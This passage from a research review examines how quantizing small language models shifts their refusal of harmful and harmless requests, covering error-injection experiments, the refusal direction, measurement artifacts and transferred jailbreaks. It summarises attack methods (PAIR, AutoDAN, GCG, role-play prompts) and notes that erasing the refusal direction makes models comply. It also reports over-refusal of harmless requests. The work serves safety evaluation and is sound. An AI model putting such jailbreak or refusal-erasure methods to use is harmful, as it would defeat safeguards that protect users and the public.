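Kaya added each error to the original weights and stored every copy at 16 bits, so the copies differed only in the error. Below, W is the original weights and E is the real rounding error.

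- The reversed copy has weights W − E, so every weight moves equally far in the opposite direction.
- The shuffled copies keep the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights.
- The Gaussian copies replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that the total error in each row of the matrix stays the same.
- The scaled copies use half or twice the real error.

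Kaya also made a copy with weights W + E, which should behave like the real 4-bit build if the method works. The copy gave almost the same likelihoods as that build and reproduced both shifts.

For each model, the table shows the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies in the setting where its 4-bit build had shifted.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
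| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six copies with randomly disturbed weights change by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero. The real quantized build differs clearly from these copies, by 5.8 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Llama. So disturbing the weights does not by itself shift either model in a consistent direction.

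Reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated shift. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original model, but each differed clearly from the real build. The shift changed almost linearly between the reversed error and twice the real error, rising by 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by 7.2 points per unit in Llama-3.2-3B.

This is expected if rounding changes each margin by a sum of the errors, each multiplied by how much its model weight affects the margin. Doubling every error doubles the sum, and reversing every error changes the sum's sign. Shuffling assigns the errors to different model weights, so their contributions mostly cancel.

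In Llama-3.2-3B, the shifts from the real and reversed errors don't fully cancel. Their average, which is the part that doesn't depend on direction, is −3.3 points (interval −6.6 to 0.0). Up to a third of the model's shift towards refusal may therefore be a general response to damage. The model's three shuffled copies also shift towards refusal, by an average of −4.8 points, but the Gaussian copies don't.

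#### What the half-size error reveals

In Llama-3.2-3B, half the rounding error still produced more than half of the shift, but it lowered the log-likelihood of ordinary replies by only 0.005 nats per token, compared with 0.038 for the full error. Kaya points out that a routine check of text prediction would probably miss a loss that small.

Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's own replies, which the original predicts about as well as any nearby model could. Moving the weights in either direction therefore makes the prediction worse, and for small rounding errors the likelihood loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The refusal rate isn't at an optimum, so it can change in direct proportion to the error. As the error shrinks, the likelihood loss should therefore disappear faster than the shift in refusal. The measurements fit this reasonably well. Doubling the error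 multiplied the likelihood loss by about six in both models but the shift in refusal by only 1.7.

The straight line also helps narrow down where a threshold could lie. Neither model showed a sudden jump by twice the 4-bit error, which is about the size of the error at 3 bits. But both settings put many prompts close to a tie, where the margin model predicts a gradual change. Plain requests have wider margins and could still show a threshold over the same range. Kaya cites work by Peng and colleagues (2024) in which random changes to a model's weights left its average safety intact within a certain distance of the original. This fits the idea that the error has to exceed a margin before refusal fails.

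#### How far the experiment goes

Kaya tested the full set of copies for only two models, with one pattern of rounding error each and six random draws. A smaller set of copies of Qwen3-4B, whose 4-bit build hadn't shifted, stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

Six random copies are a small sample, because a single random error can have a large effect. One shuffled copy of Llama-3.2-3B moved 7.3 points towards refusal and one Gaussian copy moved 6.5 points towards compliance. Kaya's comparison of the real build with the random average accounts for the choice of prompts, but it doesn't measure how unusual the real error is among errors of that size. If the six random copies are a fair sample, a seventh would land as far from their average as the real build about 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B.

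The experiment supports the claim that each shift depends on the particular pattern of errors. It is much weaker evidence that real rounding errors are more harmful, or more directed, than random ones, because the real 4-bit pattern may be one of many possible patterns, each with its own effect on refusal. Testing more random error patterns would settle this with fairly little compute, as would rounding the same weights on slightly different grids.

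The pattern doesn't determine everything about a build. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to do badly on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. They measured how well builds predict text, not whether they refuse. But the two findings are compatible if the model and the prompt determine which decisions rounding can easily change, and the build determines whether the model refuses in those cases.

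### The refusal direction

A *refusal direction* is a pattern in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Researchers find it by averaging the activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtracting the average over a set of harmless ones. Erasing this direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If rounding damages refusal, the damage may therefore be visible along this direction.

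*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) examines the refusal direction in versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct compressed with two quantization methods, LLM.int8() and AWQ, or two kinds of pruning, which sets many weights to zero. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model tested. After quantization, the most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as before, whereas after pruning it usually came from a different layer or position.

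They argue that this explains why quantized models tend to stay safer than pruned ones, but their own results cast some doubt on it. In one pruned copy of Llama 3, the direction's source didn't move, yet attacks that add a hostile string to the prompt succeeded 13% of the time, up from 1%. In another, the source did move, and the same attacks succeeded only 4% of the time. The safety comparison also covers only pruned models, so it can't show whether a quantized model with an intact direction refuses as often as the original.

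Kadadekar's builds suggest that quantization may not reduce refusals by turning the refusal direction. The cosine between the direction before and after quantization was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, so the direction turned by no more than about 14 degrees. It turned no more in the builds that lost many refusals than in the others.

The cosine measures where the direction points, not how far a prompt moves the activations along it. A quantized model could therefore keep the direction while its activations move too little along it to trigger a refusal.

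Kaya measured that movement in all the builds and artificial copies, just before the model writes its next token. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real 4-bit error moved the activations away from refusal by 0.80, half the error by 0.36 and twice the error by 2.16. The reversed error moved them slightly towards refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real error moved them towards refusal by 0.13, and the reversed error moved them away from it by the same amount. These movements match the direction of the behavioural shifts, except that Llama-3.2-3B's doubled error moved the activations away from refusal although that copy complied least of all.

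Movement along the refusal direction didn't reliably predict which builds would behave differently. Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 build moved 0.61 away from refusal, nearly as far as the ordinary 4-bit build, but didn't comply more. The ordinary 4-bit build moved further on jailbreak prompts, by 1.42, but its compliance on them didn't rise significantly. Across 15 builds and copies of this model, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which could be chance (p = 0.10). For Llama-3.2-3B, it was −0.54 across 14 and only just significant.

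An average over prompts may be too crude a measure. A refusal flips only if rounding error overcomes the model's preference for refusing that particular prompt, so when the model strongly prefers one response, rounding can shift that preference a lot without changing the reply. The measurement also comes from one layer and one token position, while rounding affects every later layer and token.

So far, the evidence is only correlational. A stronger test would be to apply the repair that Chhabra and Khalili propose, which adds the refusal direction back into a compressed model's activations. If adding 0.80 along that direction to the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build returned its compliance to the original level, without making it refuse harmless requests, the lost movement would be a good candidate for the cause.

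A model can also recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) therefore measure recognition separately in *Silent Alarm*. Before the model writes anything, they read from its activations which words it is closest to using, and check whether words about danger or illegality appear more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. When a quantized build complies with harmful requests, this check shows whether it has lost the ability to recognise harm or only the link between recognising harm and refusing.

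### Neurons that respond to harmful requests

Kadadekar also looked for damage in individual neurons, and defined safety-associated neurons as the 5% in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance.

But the ratio was about the same in builds that kept their refusals as in builds that lost them (p = 0.979), so it can't be used to identify the failing builds. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token didn't identify them either. The comparison included only 17 models and builds, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

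By the weighted-sum account, a large error in these neurons can weaken refusal, strengthen it, or cancel out, depending on how the errors align with the weights that affect the margin. Neurons that react strongly to harmful prompts may also have larger weights, which would give them larger rounding errors for reasons unrelated to safety.

The ratio fits Banterhearts' suggestion that AWQ and GPTQ protect ordinary text while weakening refusal. To support that explanation, the ratio would have to be lower in builds that treat all weights alike, but Kadadekar measured it only in AWQ and GPTQ. The obvious next step is to measure it in the Q4_K_M builds, which kept nearly all their refusals.

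## Why some low-bit models refuse more

Rounding error can push a model towards refusal as well as away from it, so some low-bit builds should refuse more than their originals. But a study can also record a higher refusal rate, or a lower attack success rate, for a model that is no readier to refuse. There are four main explanations:

- Readier to refuse: the model declines more requests, including harmless ones.
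- Recognised wording: the model refuses as often as before, but more of its refusals contain a phrase on the detector's list.
- Broken text: the model writes nonsense, and the detector or judge counts the nonsense as refusal.
- Lost ability: the model tries to answer but can't follow a disguised request or write a usable harmful reply, so attack success falls without any extra refusals.

They predict different results.

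| Explanation | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Wording of refusals | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readier to refuse | more refusals, fewer harmful answers | more refusals, mainly of borderline requests | much the same | intact |
| Recognised wording | higher keyword rate, as many harmful answers | no more real refusals | more stock phrases | intact |
| Broken text | more apparent refusals, fewer harmful answers | more apparent refusals, fewer useful answers | few normal openings | poor |
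| Lost ability | fewer harmful answers, no more refusals | fewer useful answers to complicated requests | the same | intact, but replies miss the point |

### Harmless prompts

Kaya gave each build two sets of harmless requests: the safe XSTest prompts, which are plainly worded, and WildJailbreak's disguised ones. The table gives the percentage that each build fully or partly refused.

| Model | XSTest, original | XSTest, 4-bit | XSTest, MXFP4 | Disguised, original | Disguised, 4-bit | Disguised, MXFP4 |
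| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 9.5 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 19.6 | 32.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6 | 18.8 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 19.5 |

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful jailbreaks about 10 points less often than the original, but it also refused harmless requests in the same style 5.7 points more often (interval 1.4 to 10.0). It refused 17 harmless requests that the original didn't, and the original refused 5 that the 4-bit build didn't. Kaya hadn't registered this comparison in advance or corrected it for multiple tests, so the p-value of 0.017 is weaker evidence than it looks. The MXFP4 build had a similar split of 15 to 5, which gives the result some support.

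A measure from signal detection theory can show whether the build also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the model gives each request a harmfulness score, the scores follow one bell curve for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, and the model declines any request above a cut-off. If the curves are equally wide, the distance between them, in standard deviations, is:

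- d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests declined) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests declined)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the cut-off changes both shares but doesn't change d′. The original Llama-3.2-3B declined 55.0% of the harmful jailbreaks, counting every reply that didn't fulfil the request, and 9.5% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.44. The 4-bit build declined 65.2% of the harmful ones and 15.2% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.39 + 1.03 = 1.42. Both models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, as expected if only the cut-off moved. With this many prompts, though, the comparison could miss a change in d′ of about 0.2 in either direction.

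On the XSTest prompts, the 4-bit build refused no more than the original. Some labels changed, with 14 requests moving towards refusal and 15 away from it. So the build seems more likely than the original to refuse requests that look like jailbreaks, but not harmless requests in general.

Qwen3-4B shows the same link in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit build refused 8.6 points fewer of the disguised harmless requests (a split of 21 to 3). It also fulfilled 3.8 points more of the harmful ones, but that rise was not significant after correction.

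In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas and colleagues also used the safe XSTest prompts, with WildGuard as the judge. The pooled refusal rate for their eight models hardly changed, from 18.6% at full precision to 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusal changed significantly in four of the models, rising in two and falling in two. The table compares these changes with the same models' results on AdvBench, as scored by the corrected keyword detector. An asterisk marks a significant shift.

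| Model at 4 bits | Shift in refusal, harmful prompts | Shift in refusal, harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2* |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8* | −7.2* |

On AdvBench alone, the first three models would have appeared unchanged. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly every AdvBench prompt at both precisions, but at the lower precision it refused 38 fewer of the 250 harmless prompts. Borderline harmless requests can therefore reveal a change in a model's readiness to refuse that doesn't show up with plainly harmful ones.

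The 22.4-point rise in Qwen2.5-0.5B is the largest increase in refusal here, but it isn't a safety gain, because the build refused barely more of the harmful prompts than before. The model may have become much readier to refuse. Or, because a model this small has little ability to lose, it may have written more confused replies that WildGuard misclassified as refusals. Reading a few dozen of the replies would show which explanation is right.

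Some models refuse slightly more harmful prompts after quantization, but no more harmless ones. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 313 harmful and 320 harmless prompts. At 4 bits, refusal of the harmful prompts rose by 2.0, 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points, while refusal of the harmless ones fell by 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4. A greater general readiness to refuse should have raised both. However, the largest rise is about 11 replies, which chance could explain, and the study counted refusals by matching patterns at the start of each reply.

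That search can miss every refusal. It found none in the responses of a safety-trained variant of Qwen3-4B, which typically open by pointing out that the request is illegal and then suggest something safer. If rounding changed only that opening, the measured refusal rate could jump from zero even though the model complied with just as many requests as before.

### Llama-3.2-3B at 3 bits

Something like this may have happened to Llama-3.2-3B in Kadadekar's tests. Its refusal rate, measured by keyword, rises from 76.4% at full precision to 95.0% at Q3_K_S and 92.7% at Q2_K. The judge labelled every reply a refusal, even at full precision, so its labels can't confirm or refute the increase.

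Banterhearts gives two conflicting explanations. One is that the damaged model refuses everything by default. The other is that it writes garbled text that happens to match the detector's patterns.

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, gives some evidence that the model doesn't refuse everything. The score is the share of questions on which a model avoids the stereotyped answer, so a model that refused every question should score close to 100%. Llama-3.2-3B scored 96.5% at full precision, 94.4% at Q3_K_S and 78.8% at Q2_K. At Q2_K it gave the stereotyped answer to about 42 of the 198 questions, so it can't have been refusing everything, and it probably wasn't writing only nonsense either.

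Two other results make garbled text a less likely explanation. Garbling seems to have helped lower the keyword rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K. If it raised the rate in Llama-3.2-3B, the more heavily compressed Q2_K build should have scored higher than Q3_K_S, but it scored slightly lower.

Llama-3.2-3B's keyword refusal rate rose by 19 points at Q3_K_S, but its text quality probably didn't collapse. Kadadekar has a category for builds whose refusal rate rises by at least 5 points while quality falls by at least 5, and Banterhearts lists no builds in it. If the category uses keyword rates, as Kadadekar's list of builds with hidden refusal losses does, then this build's quality fell by less than 5 points. Neither document states which rate the category uses. A smaller loss is still likely, because across this model's builds, higher keyword refusal tended to go with lower text quality (a correlation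 of −0.46).

A change in wording would explain the higher refusal rate at least as well. Of the 220 replies at full precision, the judge counted 52 as refusals that the keyword detector missed. At Q3_K_S, there were only 11. If 41 refusals had switched from an unlisted phrase to a listed one, the keyword rate would have risen to 95% with no additional refusals. Banterhearts acknowledges that the detector misses contractions such as "I can't". The detector must catch some of them, since Llama-3.2-1B's most common refusal opens with "I can't assist with", but a small change in wording could easily determine whether a reply counts as a refusal.

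Wording also explains the result at Q4_K_M, where the keyword rate fell by 10 points before rising by 29 at the next level down. A model can use the listed phrases less often at one level and more often at another. Its readiness to refuse could also fall and then rise. Garbled text is an unlikely cause of the fall, because Q4_K_M rarely damages a model's writing.

A real rise in refusal is still possible. The judge seems to over-count this model's refusals, so it may have mislabelled some of the 52 replies that were actually compliance. If so, the Q3_K_S build may have refused jailbreaks that the original answered, much as Kaya's 4-bit build did.

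Reading those 52 replies beside the Q3_K_S build's replies to the same prompts would take an afternoon and could show which explanation is right. If both models declined in different words, only the wording changed. If the original complied and the build declined, the build became more likely to refuse. If the build's reply is nonsense containing a stock phrase, Banterhearts' explanation is right.

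### Phi-2 at 2 bits

With Phi-2, the two measures diverge in the opposite direction. The judge's refusal rate rises from 70.0% at full precision to 78.2% at Q3_K_S and 79.1% at Q2_K, while the keyword rate falls slightly, from 58.6% at full precision to 55.0% at Q2_K.

By the judge's labels, Phi-2's refusal rate rises by 9.1 points at Q2_K, or about 20 replies. That is half the smallest change detectable by Banterhearts' calculation, though a paired test would be more sensitive. The similar rate at Q3_K_S also makes chance a less likely explanation. But Phi-2 is the only one of the six models for which the judge's labels show a clear rise, and singling it out for that reason exaggerates the evidence.

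Greater use of refusal phrases that the keyword detector recognises can't explain this case, because it would raise the keyword refusal rate without changing the judge's. The replies that need explaining are those the judge counts as refusals but the detector doesn't, of which there are at least 25 at full precision and at least 53 at Q2_K.

Banterhearts suspects that the judge, which had no label for nonsense, labeled garbled text as refusal. On BBQ, Phi-2's score rises from 84.8% at full precision to 99.0% at Q2_K, so the number of stereotyped answers drops from about 30 to 2. Phi-2 probably stopped committing to an answer and instead refused, chose "unknown" or rambled, since losing most of its precision is unlikely to have made it that much fairer.

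Phi-2's output can't all be nonsense, though. The refusals that the detector caught became an average of 46 tokens shorter, and their most common opening changed from "I'm sorry, but as" to "I'm sorry, but I". Its keyword refusal rate on jailbreaks also seems to have risen by about 9 points, and those replies contain a refusal phrase. Phi-2 may therefore produce some broken text and also have a somewhat greater tendency to refuse jailbreaks. A judge with a label for incoherent replies could show how much of each there is.

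### Attacks that stop working

Attack success can fall because a quantized model has become worse at carrying out complicated requests. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) seem to show this most clearly in *HarmLevelBench*. They wrote 56 "How to" questions, covering seven topics at eight levels of harm, and used them to attack Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, and versions of it quantized with AWQ and GPTQ.

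Three of the attacks search for a prompt that works on a particular model. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request over several rounds, AutoDAN repeatedly varies a jailbreak text and keeps the versions that work best, and GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. An attack is *transferred* if the attacker develops it on the original model and reuses it on a quantized build. The table gives the attack success rate (in per cent, as rated by people) and the share of replies that contained a refusal phrase.

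| Attack | Success on original | Success on AWQ, transferred | Success on GPTQ, transferred | Success on AWQ, developed on AWQ | Refusal phrases, original | Refusal phrases, AWQ, transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 85.7 | 7.1 | 41.1 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 71.4 | 67.9 | 92.9 | 1.8 | 53.6 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 0 | 46.4 |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a model more robust to transferred attacks and possibly more vulnerable to direct ones. The evidence for greater vulnerability is weak. Plain questions succeeded 44.6% of the time on the AWQ build, against 33.9% on the original model, a difference of only six questions. By the human ratings, attacks developed on the AWQ build succeeded less often than those developed on the original.

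The drop in the success rate of transferred attacks is too large to dismiss as chance, but lost ability explains it poorly. If the build had attempted answers and failed, refusal phrases wouldn't have become so much more common. With GCG, success fell by 50 points and refusal phrases rose by 46. Some replies contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful help, particularly with AutoDAN, but the build clearly refused in words more often.

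The AWQ build had not necessarily become more likely to refuse. The attacker kept prompts because they worked on the original model, so some of them should fail on any model with slightly different weights. Developing the attack on the AWQ build instead recovered about 70% of the lost success with PAIR, 75% with AutoDAN and 46% with GCG. The remaining loss could reflect a real change in refusal, some lost ability, or the difficulty of searching for a prompt on rounded weights. Role-play prompts, which don't depend on such a search, succeeded 69.6% of the time on both the original and the AWQ build.

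Kaya's tests of Llama-3.2-3B give more direct evidence against lost ability as the cause. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening for the response, the 4-bit build fulfilled jailbreak prompts nearly as often as the original. A model that couldn't understand the disguised request, or couldn't write the answer, should have failed even with the opening. The 4-bit build seems able to fulfill these prompts but less likely to start doing so.

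Kaya also compared SORRY-Bench requests in their basic phrasing with rewritten versions. If lost ability explained the drop in compliance, the drop should be larger on the rewritten versions. Instead, it was 1.0 point smaller (interval −5.6 to +7.9), and 5.0 points smaller in the MXFP4 build. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect of disguise, but the results show no sign of one.

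Another way to isolate lost ability is to quantize a model whose refusal has been removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues quantized a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction had been erased. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, or about nine replies, although the pattern search found no refusals before or after quantization. Slightly weaker answers would explain the drop. The researchers suggest instead that rounding partly undid the erasure, because the model's internal signs of recognising danger became stronger. In either case the drop is small, so this model lost little of its ability to give harmful answers at 4 bits.

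### When more refusal is a safety gain

A quantized model has become safer if it gives fewer harmful answers, declines coherently, and refuses no more harmless requests than before. This requires an increase in d′, the distance between the harmful and the harmless requests.

Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 8 bits may have made it more likely to refuse harmful requests specifically. Its refusal rate on AdvBench prompts rose by 10 to 12 points, depending on the detector, while no 8-bit model in Abbas and colleagues' study changed by more than 3.6 points on harmless prompts from XSTest. But AdvBench and XSTest also differ in style, so a model that had become more likely to refuse blunt commands would give the same result.

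Llama-3.2-3B in MXFP4 is another example. On 562 plain harmful requests with no supplied opening, it gave harmful replies to 1.4%, against 6.4% for the original. Twenty-nine requests got a harmful reply from the original but not from the MXFP4 build, and one got the reverse. The build's refusals of XSTest prompts rose by only 1.2 points (interval −3.2 to +5.6). For plain requests, that looks like a gain. Among disguised requests, the build refused 4.8 points more of the harmless ones, so some of the extra safety would come with less help for users.

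A model that gives fewer harmful replies isn't necessarily better at recognising harm. In the smallest Qwen3 model that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested, harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8% at 4 bits, while the model's internal separation of harmful from harmless prompts got slightly worse.

If a model refuses more harmful and harmless prompts alike, the value of the change depends on what share of requests is harmful. Suppose Llama-3.2-3B receives 10,000 jailbreak-style requests, 5% of them harmful. By Kaya's figures, the 4-bit build would give about 50 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 540 more harmless requests. The harmful answers prevented would outnumber the extra refusals of harmless requests only if more than about 36% of such requests were harmful. One harmful answer may matter far more than one needless refusal, but a refusal rate measured only on harmful prompts doesn't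 count needless refusals.

### A test that separates the explanations

The smallest useful test needs the original model, one quantized version of it and four sets of prompts: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless counterpart in the same style. The original model should answer some of the harmful prompts and refuse some of the harmless ones, so that the refusal rate on each kind can rise or fall after quantization.

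Each reply is labeled a refusal, compliance or incoherent. The incoherent label should also cover readable replies that miss the point of the request, since a model that has lost ability would produce those. Kaya's judge could label a reply incoherent, but it grouped refusals and failed attempts together as "not complying". A keyword detector should run on the same replies, because the wording explanation is about the difference between the detector's count and the judge's.

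The changes between the original's label and the build's label on the same prompt then distinguish the explanations.

- If the build is readier to refuse, replies move from compliance to refusal on harmful and harmless prompts.
- If only the wording has changed, few labels move but the keyword rate rises.
- If the text is broken, replies become incoherent on all four sets, including the plain harmless one.
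- If the model has lost ability, replies become incoherent mainly on the two disguised sets.
- If the build is safer, replies move from compliance to refusal on the harmful prompts alone.

More than one of these can happen in the same build, and the counts show how much each contributes. Abbas and colleagues split lost refusals into harmful help, harmless non-refusals and detector errors, which is a good example of how to report such counts.

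About 200 prompts per set would be enough to detect large effects. In Kaya's disguised harmless set, about a tenth of the labels changed for Llama-3.2-3B. At that rate, 200 prompts could reliably detect a shift of about 6 points, and 400 could detect one of 4 or 5. Using 200 prompts per set would take 1,600 replies. If 10% to 20% of the labels change, a person would need to read 80 to 160 pairs of replies, plus a sample of those whose labels stayed the same.
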